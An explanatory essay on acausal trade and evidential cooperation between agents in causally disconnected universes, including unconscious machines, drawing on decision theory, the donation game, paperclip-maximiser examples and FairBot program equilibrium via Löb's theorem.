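# Acausal trade with universes that have no conscious observers

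## What the question is and what it assumes

Acausal trade is cooperation for mutual gain between agents who cannot influence or communicate with each other. Each agent works out what it can about the other and, on that basis, does something the other values. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Writers usually picture the partners as civilisations in parts of reality too far apart to ever meet.

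One of those civilisations might be a population of machines that model their surroundings, make plans and carry them out, with the goal of turning as much matter as they can into a certain kind of crystal. Nothing in their universe, including the machines, feels anything. People on Earth have no use for the crystals but could make a few using few resources. The machines could do the same with forests or cathedrals, which are of no use to them, and some people would be glad that such things existed even where nobody could ever see them. The question is whether the machines might make forests if people made crystals, and what the machines would have to be like for people to reasonably hope so. No published work seems to address exactly this question, so an answer has to combine the literature on acausal cooperation with the literature on agency and value without consciousness.

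### Where the partners would be

Two regions are causally disconnected when no signal or influence can pass between them. This report uses "multiverse" and "universe" as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses them. A multiverse is any reality large enough to hold vast numbers of civilisations in causally disconnected regions. The universes are those regions, whatever separates them, so they could be very distant parts of ordinary space.

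Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, collects the reasons for thinking that reality is that large. Space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model then available. The universe may go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, with different civilisations in different cycles. Eternal inflation, another cosmological theory, implies many universes with different particles and physical constants. Oesterheld adds a prudential argument: even at a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, our decisions matter much more if they do, so we should choose mainly with that case in mind. (He grants that this fails for some values. Someone who cares about average welfare has more influence in a small universe than in a large one.)

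The question assumes that some region contains intelligent machinery but no experience. Such a region is hard to rule out in an infinite space or among universes with varied physics, but nobody has evidence of one.

### Two routes to cooperation

The possible profit is easy to see in an example of Oesterheld's. Someone cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and lives in a world where little is left. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or she can add 100 units to the goals of distant agents who also want happy lives, art and science. Elsewhere an agent who cares about art and interesting things has the opposite surplus: her world is full of them, and also full of suffering that she could relieve at little cost. If both do the cheap favour, both come out far ahead by their own standards. (The numbers presuppose that one can compare utility between agents, a difficulty Oesterheld sets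 aside at this stage.)

What the example lacks is a reason for either of them to expect the favour back. There are two candidates.

On the correlation route, an agent cooperates because her choice is evidence about, or determines, the choice of anyone who reasons as she does. If she decides to do the favour after careful thought, similar reasoners probably will too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. The two agents must decide this kind of question in similar ways, but they may differ in nearly everything else, including their goals.

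On the prediction route, each side can work out whether the other cooperates, and makes its own cooperation depend on the answer. The agents need not resemble each other, but each needs a good enough model of the other, such as its source code. Oesterheld reserves the name "acausal trade" for cooperation by this route, and treats superrationality as the special case in which the agents already know that they correlate and can skip the modelling. Here the term covers both routes. The difference matters in practice to him because he thinks humans can use the correlation route, whereas discussion of mutual modelling has mostly concerned superintelligent AI.

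Later work goes under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of this research, but according to its *Overview* page, the topic is not a current priority.

Acausal trade can be modelled with few assumptions. In *Acausal trade*, each agent sits in its own room, exists with some probability, and has a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world according to how much the agent wants it. Each agent acts only in its own room, and may give up some of its own utility to raise another's. The agents never meet, and may not be sure that the others exist. The model makes no assumption about whether the agents have experiences.

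### Which decision theory the trade needs

On some accounts of rationality, some rational agents will refuse such a bargain. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969, is the standard illustration of why. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, a highly accurate predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects her to take that box alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the problem as a conflict between two principles. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, yet agents who take only the opaque box can expect to leave much richer.

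Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected results. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, so she takes both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. She takes one box, because doing so means that the million is almost certainly there. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. If the predictor ran a copy of that procedure, her choice also settles the prediction, so she takes one box. The dispute between these theories continues, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for the causal side.

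*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that agents who follow CDT will not cooperate with anyone they cannot affect, and that it would be foolish to cooperate with them, because they would not return the favour. Two evidential agents could cooperate if each thought it likely that they would reach the same decision. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* says that FDT and some unorthodox variants of CDT also support cooperation. So the trade assumes that both the people and the machines follow one of these theories that support cooperation.

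### The donation game

Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's to illustrate the correlation route. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. They learn from the letter that the organiser picked them because they think alike about odd problems of this sort.

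| What the other 19 do | Payoff for sending C | Payoff for sending D |
|---|---|---|
| All send C | $38 | $43 |
| All send D | $0 | $5 |

Sending D earns $5 more than sending C in both rows and in every case between them. According to standard game theory, everyone should therefore send D, and if they do, they each get $5. If they all sent C instead, they would each get $38.

If the other 19 players are exact copies of the player, each deciding deterministically in exactly the same circumstances, they cannot give different answers from hers. D is still better against any fixed set of answers, but only two outcomes are now possible, $38 each or $5 each, and her reasoning determines which one occurs. Small differences between the copies should not matter much. A copy that had lost a childhood memory or received the letter in a different typeface would still very probably answer as she does.

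An evidential reasoner can have reason to send C even when the other players are far from perfect copies of her. Let *p* be the probability that any given other player sends C if she sends C, and *q* the probability that he sends C if she sends D. She expects 38*p* dollars from C and 38*q* + 5 from D, so she should send C when *p* − *q* is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. This means that choosing C over D must raise the number of cooperators she expects among the other 19 by more than 2.5. Oesterheld doubts that correlations between real people are often as strong as the story assumes, and thinks the conditions for superrationality usually fail on Earth, where we have plenty of other evidence about what people will do.

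The record of the real game supports him. When Hofstadter tried a similar one on his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, and some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over it. He wanted to cooperate, but he followed the reasoning of CDT, that his choice would not affect anyone else's and he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed.

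Information can also destroy the cooperation. In a variant of Oesterheld's, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these games tells the player, before she posts her card, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so D looks better. But the postal worker tells everyone much the same thing, so nearly everyone defects, as predicted. An updateless agent avoids this by following the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in, which was to send C whatever the postal worker might say. Oesterheld favours building updatelessness into one's decision theory. Both evidential and functional agents can be updateless, and whether to be so is a separate question from the one that divides them.

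The calculation doesn't depend on the players feeling anything. Each has a quantity they want to increase, and they all share a way of deciding. If we replace the twenty people with twenty copies of a program that acts to raise the number in its own account, the table stays the same. This goes only slightly further than Oesterheld's own example, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* opens with a dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code.

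### Consciousness, zombies and Vulcans

A conscious observer is a being that has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. This is phenomenal consciousness, as Chalmers uses the term in *Sentience and Moral Status*. It includes sensory experience, the experience of thinking and acting, and affective experience, which is pleasant or unpleasant. "Sentience" sometimes means all of this and sometimes only the affective part, so it is better to avoid the word here.

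A philosophical zombie behaves exactly as a conscious being does but has no experience. The crystal-makers need not be zombies, because they need not behave like anything conscious. They are unconscious agents, meaning systems that model their world and choose actions for their expected results, without having any experience. Whether such systems really have goals is disputed. The zombie is still the sharper test for the correlation route, because a zombie decision theorist would write the same papers as her conscious twin and send the same letter back to Hofstadter. If correlation depends on what a decision procedure outputs, their decisions correlate perfectly even though the zombie has no experience.

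The other imaginary being, the Vulcan, is conscious but experiences nothing as pleasant or unpleasant. Vulcans perceive and think, and Chalmers holds that they can have projects, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, because they judge those projects important. No known human is a Vulcan. The closest real case Chalmers gives is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels little or no pain, fear or sadness but has plenty of pleasant experiences.

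Chalmers invented his Vulcans for an argument about moral status, meaning which beings matter for their own sake. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) describes the main positions: many philosophers think that pleasant or unpleasant experience is necessary for moral significance, some think that consciousness of any kind is, and few think that neither is. Whether a being can trade is a separate question. Oesterheld describes a version of the donation game in which twenty pure sadists play for time spent torturing someone. Morally they ought to defect, since that means less torture, but given their goals it is rational to cooperate, for the same reason as before. If the argument for cooperating still holds when the players have such bad goals, it is hard to see why it should require players whose own welfare counts.

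### Three readings of the phrase

"No local conscious observers" is ambiguous. It could mean that the universe never contains any experience, whatever its source. It could mean that the universe has no native observers, meaning conscious beings that arose there. Its inhabitants might then still create conscious beings, either as their side of a trade with a partner who values such beings or in the course of predicting what a conscious partner would do. Or it could mean that the universe contains no pleasant or unpleasant experience, in which case a universe of Vulcans, who are conscious but have no such experiences, would qualify.

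From here on, "no conscious observers" means "no native observers" unless a case specifies otherwise. Ruling out all experience would settle some of the question by definition. People may want their trading partners to create conscious lives more than cathedrals, and a universe without any experience could not supply them. Ruling out experience might also prevent the machines from trading by predicting people, if a sufficiently faithful model of a person is itself conscious.

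### What a partner must be like

Correlation alone does not make a partner worth helping, since an agent may reason exactly as we do and still have values that leave nothing to trade. Oesterheld therefore lists five conditions that a collaborator has to meet in order to gain from the compromise:

1. It cares, at least to some extent, about states of the world, and not only about its own mental states or actions.
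2. It cares about what happens in regions where other cooperators may be.
3. Others can infer and understand its values in enough detail.
4. Others have some power to serve those values.
5. Serving them produces gains from compromise, so that everyone does better when all follow the same kind of policy than when nobody cooperates.

In the version Oesterheld recommends, all parties act on one compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their separate utility functions. No two parties have to exchange favours directly. Earth might help a civilisation that cannot help Earth, because choosing to do so makes it more likely that some other civilisation, which Earth cannot help, chooses the same way.

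Experience is not among the five conditions. Mental states appear only in the first condition, to exclude agents who care about nothing outside themselves. So the crystal-makers qualify if the list is taken at face value. Oesterheld does not claim this when giving the list. It is an inference, and it could be wrong if one of the conditions requires experience without mentioning it. The following cases test whether any of them does.

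The lack of consciousness is most likely to matter in the word "cares". Chalmers notes that caring could be defined as affective, in which case the machines would fail the first two conditions for trade. He thinks that having goals and being ready to act on them is already a kind of valuing. The lack of consciousness could also make it harder to know the partner's values. Oesterheld hopes to estimate distant values from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution, but these may be poor guides to machines that want crystals and have never felt anything. Both sides also have to gain from the trade. A person who cares only about how conscious beings fare gains nothing from a forest that no one will ever see, however reliably the machines would plant it.

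## Two goal-maximisers that feel nothing

The simplest test of whether trade needs experience has two partners without it who want things that are easy to count. Oesterheld describes such a pair, the Maximizer Monarchs, although he uses them as an example of partners who cannot trade. A queen rules one universe and wants as many paperclips as possible, and a king rules another and wants as many staples as possible. Each has 100 tons of steel and knows that the other exists, and both use the same decision algorithm.

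He doesn't specify whether the monarchs are conscious. Suppose that neither is, and that both are planning systems that run factories. "She" and "he" then only distinguish the queen from the king. The usual definition of such an agent allows this. *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, defines an expected paperclip maximiser as an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. In his more detailed version, the agent's utility grows in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts. The definition requires beliefs, actions and a count of paperclips, and doesn't mention experience.

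The monarchs' goals do need to include what exists in the other universe. A queen who wanted paperclips only in her own universe would fail Oesterheld's second condition for a collaborator, and nothing the king did in his would further her goal.

### Why the original monarchs have nothing to trade

Say that a ton of steel makes one unit of paperclips or one unit of staples in either universe. If each monarch serves itself, the queen gets 100 units of paperclips and the king 100 units of staples. If each serves the other, they get exactly the same amounts, made in a different place. If only one of them is generous, that one gets nothing and the other gets 200. The total is always 200, so one monarch can gain only what the other loses. This is a zero-sum game, and Oesterheld concludes that no form of cooperation helps either of them. (He assumes that nobody can build staples out of paperclips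 or the reverse.)

The shared decision algorithm doesn't change this. Even with perfect correlation, when the queen can be sure that the king will return the favour, she only gets a tie, and with any weaker correlation she expects to lose.

Oesterheld thinks zero-sum cases are rare, because a given resource usually suits one goal better than another and because many goals are compatible. Citizens can be both happy and virtuous, for example, though a piece of steel can't be both a paperclip and a staple. But differences in efficiency don't always favour trade. In his second version, the Ever-improving Maximizer Monarchs, each factory becomes more efficient the more it makes of one product, so each monarch does best to make only its own. The queen is also better placed to make paperclips because she has presumably made a lot of them already and may be unsure exactly what kind of staple the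 king likes. If a ton of steel made 3 units of the ruler's own good or 1 of the other's, the queen would have to give up 300 units of paperclips to provide 100 units of staples.

### When each universe suits the other's goal

Both monarchs gain from trade only if each is better at making the product the other wants. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Oesterheld's, that a ton of steel makes 1 unit of paperclips or 3 units of staples in the queen's universe, and 1 unit of staples or 3 units of paperclips in the king's. Perhaps each took over a planet whose previous owners had built factories for the product the other monarch wants. Cooperating means making what the other monarch wants, and defecting means making what one wants oneself.

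| | King cooperates | King defects |
|---|---|---|
| Queen cooperates | 300 paperclips, 300 staples | 0 paperclips, 400 staples |
| Queen defects | 400 paperclips, 0 staples | 100 paperclips, 100 staples |

Two cooperating monarchs make 600 units in total, and two defecting monarchs make 200. Each is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. It has the same structure as the donation game but only two players. Nothing crosses between the universes, so the queen will never see or use the 300 units of paperclips in the king's universe. She doesn't need to, because she only wants them to exist.

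Gains can also arise without lopsided factories. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* has an example, adapted from work by Stuart Armstrong, in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of utility for every unit that either of them spends on her goal. Bob's goal gets harder to advance in each place as work on it there proceeds, so *x* units spent in one place give him √(2*x*) units of utility. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead spends half a unit on Bob's goal and Bob spends one unit on hers, she gets 10.5 and he gets 1 + √8, or about 3.83. The same would apply to the monarchs if the first staples in any universe were easy to make and later ones were hard. It would then be easy to start making staples in a universe that had none, even if its ruler had no use for them.

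### How much correlation is enough

The queen still needs a reason to expect the king's paperclips. As in the donation game, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the other player cooperates if she cooperates and if she defects. Under EDT she compares two expected amounts:

- If she cooperates, she makes no paperclips and expects 300*p* units from the king.
- If she defects, she makes 100 units herself and expects 300*q* units from the king.

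Cooperating is better when 300*p* is greater than 100 + 300*q*, or when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. This threshold is her cost of cooperating divided by the benefit she would receive if the king cooperated. Oesterheld gives an equivalent general rule that the benefit must exceed the cost divided by *p* − *q*. In one of his examples, each of two agents is 80% likely to do what the other does, so *p* − *q* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the benefit has to be at least five thirds of the cost. The original monarchs can never pass this test, because their cost equals their benefit and *p* − *q* would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for two probabilities.

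Suppose *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.25, a difference of 0.5. The queen expects 225 units if she cooperates and 175 if she defects, so she should cooperate. She gains the same 50 units by cooperating for any other pair of probabilities that differ by 0.5. If they differed by only 0.2, cooperating would leave her 40 units worse off than defecting, so she should make paperclips.

What matters to the queen is how much her cooperation raises the probability that the king cooperates. A king who is 90% likely to cooperate whatever she does is a very reliable partner, but he gives her no reason to cooperate, because she expects 270 units if she does and 370 if she doesn't. A king who usually defects can give her a reason, provided her cooperation makes his much more likely.

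*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests treating partial similarity as doubt about whether the other agent belongs to the class of similar cooperators. For the monarchs, a difference of 0.5 between *p* and *q* could mean an even chance that the king runs the queen's decision procedure and therefore does as she does. Otherwise he runs something unrelated and his choice is independent of hers, so whatever he is likely to do adds equally to *p* and *q* and cancels when *q* is subtracted from *p*. The difference is therefore 0.5, the probability that he runs the same procedure.

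### The same case under CDT, EDT and FDT

Under CDT the queen takes the king's act as fixed, although she doesn't know what it is. If he is making paperclips, she gets 400 units by defecting or 300 by cooperating. If he is making staples, she gets 100 by defecting or nothing by cooperating. Defecting gets her 100 more units in both cases, so she defects, however closely his reasoning matches hers. A king who follows CDT does the same, and each gets 100 units.

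Under EDT the answer depends on *p* − *q*. If the difference is 0.5, she cooperates, and so does a king with the same beliefs about her. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* calls this outcome a dependency equilibrium, a set of joint beliefs under which each agent's action has the best expected result given what that action indicates about the others. The paper proves that any outcome everyone prefers to the ordinary non-cooperative equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Two monarchs who follow EDT can therefore consistently hold beliefs that lead them to cooperate, but the proof doesn't show that they would hold those beliefs. If their actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are the ordinary ones, so each monarch works for its own goal at home.

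Under FDT, the queen considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave each answer. If the king runs the same procedure and faces the mirror image of her problem, its output determines what both of them do. She gets 300 units if the output is to cooperate and 100 if it is to defect, so she cooperates. If she thinks there is only an even chance that he runs her procedure, cooperating means giving up 100 units for an expected 150, again a gain of 50.

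EDT and FDT agree here because the correlation comes from shared reasoning. They might disagree if it came from elsewhere. Oesterheld discusses a case of Yudkowsky's in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses much more often than people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum, but gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum seems clearly the right choice, yet a simple evidential argument counts against it, because chewing is evidence of having the gene. Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, recommends both chewing gum and cooperating with similar reasoners, because the gene, unlike those reasoners, is not an instance of one's decision procedure.

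Oesterheld doubts that EDT gives the wrong answer. If someone reads the studies and gives up gum because of an evidential calculation, she has a reason that the people in the studies didn't have, so her choice may not be evidence about her genes. If he is right, the two theories will seldom give different answers about acausal trade either. If a hardware quirk made both monarchs lean towards cooperation without passing through their reasoning, it would count for little under either theory once the queen had reasoned the matter through.

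### Can the queen's choice achieve anything?

A causal theorist would object that the cooperating queen gains nothing by giving up 100 units of paperclips, because she cannot cause the king to act as he does. An observer who could see both universes and wanted the queen to have plenty of paperclips would want her to make them, whatever the king was doing. On this view, EDT is mistaken because it favours acts that are evidence of good results, even when they don't produce those results.

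Hofstadter anticipated the charge that his argument involves strange forms of causation. Schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, he wrote, and others who do the sum correctly get the same result. Similarly, his players are not so much choosing as reasoning their way to an answer that other reasoners will also reach. This description fits two machines better than twenty people. The queen's decision results from a computation that the king also performs, so the outcomes of 400 and 0 never occur. A causal theorist can accept all this and still insist that the queen would have had 400 if she alone had departed from the shared procedure.

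Cooperators can also point out that they end up with 300 units, while causal monarchs end up with 100. The causal theorist replies that the king gave the 300 units and would have given them whatever the queen did. Oesterheld, following Yudkowsky, concludes that no experiment can decide the matter. The two sides disagree only about what would have happened if the queen had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

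CDT does sometimes recommend becoming a cooperator. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a player learns one morning that a perfect predictor will copy her atom by atom that night. The next day, she and the copies will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. The predictor also leaves her a book on using self-hypnosis to commit to any action. Once the copies exist, CDT recommends that each of them defect. But any change she makes to her mind before the copying will carry over to all the copies, so that morning CDT recommends that she read the book and commit to cooperating. More generally, it recommends that she switch to a rule of always doing what she would have committed herself to that morning.

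Such a commitment affects only copies and predictions based on her later self. It does not affect the king, because his program does not descend from the queen's and she has no influence on it. A causal queen who rewrote herself as a cooperator would therefore give up 100 units and cause no paperclips in return. Oesterheld applies the same limit to the multiverse as a whole, with a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. His argument suggests another exception, although he does not discuss it. If a causal designer wanted both paperclips and staples, and built both monarchs before sending them where they could never interact, the designer would have good reason to make them cooperators.

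The dispute is still open. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those for it, but he notes that people who reject CDT disagree about what should replace it.

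The monarchs can trade whether or not evidential decision theory (EDT) is correct, because what the king does depends on which theory he runs. Two evidential machines would fill their universes with 600 units even if causal theorists were right to call them irrational. People on Earth can't avoid the question of which theory is correct, because they have to decide what to do themselves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* mentions that anyone who gives EDT some probability may have reason to act on it without settling the question. If EDT is right, the choice bears on a vast number of distant acts, while if causal decision theory (CDT) is right, the loss is limited to one universe. Arguments of this kind always favour the theory on which more is at stake, which will make some people suspicious of them.

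### Different bodies, histories and goals

Oesterheld stipulates that the monarchs share a decision algorithm. For real agents, one would have to estimate how strongly their decisions correlate, and he suspects that this problem has no simple solution. He adds that if an agent does something only for a certain reason, her act is no evidence of how agents who don't know or care about that reason will act.

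Under this rule, a difference in bodies matters little. Oesterheld imagines seeing Anna bandage her injured right arm with her left hand. When Bob later hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm, not his right one, because Anna's reason was to treat the wound. The queen's staples correspond to the king's paperclips in the same way. Each monarch would make what the other wants because it takes few resources to make at home and because a similar reasoner faces the same choice. Their histories matter only if they have changed how the monarchs reason about such choices.

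The rule also prevents the queen from reasoning her way to the policy that everyone should make paperclips. She likes that policy because she wants paperclips. The king doesn't want them, and by the same reasoning he would conclude that everyone should make staples.

Differences in goals are harder to assess. Oesterheld argues that values and decision theory are independent in principle, since a decision theory is a method of pursuing goals and does not supply them. As weak evidence, he mentions that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both think non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, although their values differ a good deal. If he is right, a staple-maximiser could run the same decision theory as a paperclip-maximiser, or as a person who cares about art, which makes trade between them possible. But the queen's choice could still be much better evidence about other paperclip-maximisers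 than about the king.

*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents probably correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni finds something like this plausible, and takes it as a reason to doubt that people or early AIs should change what they do because of acausal cooperation. He thinks this probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. Oesterheld had allowed that values and decision algorithms might be correlated in practice, but thought it very unlikely that the link was strong enough to matter much.

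### Many queens and many kings

The multiverse might be so large that even weak correlations are enough for trade. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us, and that our cooperation makes each of the rest only 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion correlated agents, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. It doesn't matter that we also benefit many agents who give nothing back.

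DiGiovanni's point matters most in this setting. Suppose there are very many universes, half with paperclip rulers and half with staple rulers, all with the production rates used above. If the queen cooperates, other rulers of both kinds are more likely to cooperate too. She loses 100 units of paperclips for each paperclip ruler who cooperates and gains 300 for each staple ruler who does. With so many universes, her own 100 tons of steel hardly count. She should cooperate if her choice increases a staple ruler's probability of cooperating by more than a third of the increase for a paperclip ruler.

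If her choice adds 0.3 for paperclip rulers and 0.15 for staple rulers, cooperating is worthwhile, even though 0.15 would have been far too little when there was only one king. If it adds 0.9 and 0.2, she expects to lose more than she gains, and a larger multiverse increases the loss. So when there are many rulers, the correlation doesn't have to be strong, but it still has to extend to agents with different goals.

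This calculation applies a more general result in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which weights each side of the comparison by how common the agent believes each type of agent to be. The paper also notes that an agent may be confident that those who share her values cooperate, but sceptical about everyone else. It does not assess which of these attitudes is right, because it does not address what makes different agents' decisions depend on each other.

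The correlation could even be negative for some partners, so that the queen's cooperation made theirs less likely. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general pattern, because learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise one's estimate of how many others do. The average correlation in a large group also can't be far below zero, though it can be as high as one. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

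Unequal circumstances also cause difficulty. If the king had only 40 tons of steel, or made only 2 units of paperclips per ton, his problem would no longer mirror the queen's. Two copies of one algorithm can give different outputs for different inputs, so it would be unclear which of his possible acts corresponds to her making staples. Oesterheld describes a similar case in which three players have different tastes and own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake. Their algorithms correlate strongly, but it is hard to know how much vanilla a player should expect in return for giving another a piece of strawberry.

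### Whether a difference in consciousness weakens the correlation

Neither monarch is conscious. To see whether consciousness makes a difference, suppose that the queen is conscious and everything else stays the same.

Oesterheld discusses a similar case, in which a man called Luca believes that classical computation alone can't produce consciousness. Luca thinks that there are many universes that a computer could in principle simulate, and that their inhabitants are therefore unconscious. He concludes that they can still reason about problems like Newcomb's much as humans do, because calculating conditional probabilities or working with causal graphs does not require sentience. Oesterheld does not share Luca's theory of consciousness, but he accepts the rest of the reasoning. He thinks that Luca has reason to make small sacrifices to help these agents, although they can do nothing for him,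 because any benefit to him need not come from the agents he helps.

By the rule about reasons, a conscious queen's choice correlates with an unconscious king's when she cooperates for reasons that he shares. He shares the production rates and the threshold of one third as reasons because he can calculate them too. If her feelings about the choice decide it, she is acting on a reason he doesn't have, since he feels nothing.

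The people who played Hofstadter's game show how much this could matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would feel better winning a little money by cooperating than winning more by defecting. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Martin Gardner defected, with regret, after his reasoning about what the others would do led to an endless regress. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Dennett's choice is little evidence of what a machine without feelings would do. Morgan's coin toss is also little evidence of what the machine would do, but it would be just as little evidence about a conscious player.

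The correlation is weaker in Dennett's case because a feeling settled the matter and the machine has nothing with the same function. A zombie Dennett would have cooperated along with him. An unconscious machine might have cooperated too, if it had an internal signal that worked as Dennett's feeling does without being felt. So a difference in consciousness seems to weaken the correlation only when it comes with a difference in how the two agents decide. This is an inference from Oesterheld's rule, and it assumes that a system without experience can do the reasoning.

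Two machines may therefore be better partners for each other than either would be for us. Oesterheld expects that two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than two humans who are not copies. It is harder to judge how well humans correlate with such machines. CLR lists a 2023 piece on this question called *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* People who hope to trade with the crystal-makers would do best to decide by calculation and act on the result, because a machine without feelings is most likely to share that part of human decision-making.

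An agent who doubts the correlation could rely on prediction instead. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post on common objections to cooperation by correlation, points out that agents who rely on prediction usually want to verify that the other is cooperating. To do this, the queen would need to know the king's program or be able to work it out, and to allow for the possibility that he was examining hers.

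## Programs that cooperate by reasoning about each other

Game theorists and logicians have worked out in some detail what two programs can do when each can examine the other. In the standard set-up, the queen and the king each submit a computer program instead of acting directly. Each program receives the other's text as input, and the programs then choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs equal to the monarchs' divided by 100, so this section can keep them as the players.

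*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for one program that cooperates safely. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If the queen submits CliqueBot, the king gets 300 units of staples by submitting it too, and at most 100 by submitting anything else. When both submit it, neither can gain by switching. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each published the program itself in the 1980s.

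CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect, as does writing one in Python and the other in C++. People who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but two civilisations that have never been in contact would have to choose the same one by luck.

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it was written. The obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy the result, which works unless both programs do it. If both do, the queen's program runs the king's, which runs the queen's, and so on, so neither ever produces an answer. The same regress could prevent any trade in which two civilisations simulate each other.

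### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof about its opponent instead of running it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Arithmetic can express claims about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, since FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

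When FairBot plays against itself, the two copies cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One would expect both copies' searches to fail, since each seems to need the other to succeed first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do. All of them either got it wrong at first, as he had himself, or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

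By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P. This is surprising, because one would expect arithmetic to prove the first statement for every P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. So a sound system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

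FairBot is built so that the theorem applies to it:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the program, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove P.
5. Both copies find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains the second step as a hypothesis inside the formal system: if there were a proof of cooperation, the program's condition would hold and the program would cooperate. The step does not assume that such a proof exists.

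Löb's theorem holds for roughly the following reason. Logicians can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. One can check that proof step by step, so arithmetic also proves that S has a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and the theorem assumes that if P has a proof, P is true. So if S has a proof, P is true. This is S itself, so we have now proved S. Since S has a proof, P is true.

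Two FairBots written by different people also cooperate. Let A be the statement that the queen's FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the king's does. A proof of A would make B true, and a proof of B would make A true, so a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable in arithmetic. The two programs can be in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different proof systems, provided a suitable common system underlies both.

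The result depends on which outcome each program tries to prove. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the argument. If we swapped them, each program would search for a proof that the other defects, and both would find one and defect. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy and taking care to choose a good one.

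### Shorter searches and larger groups

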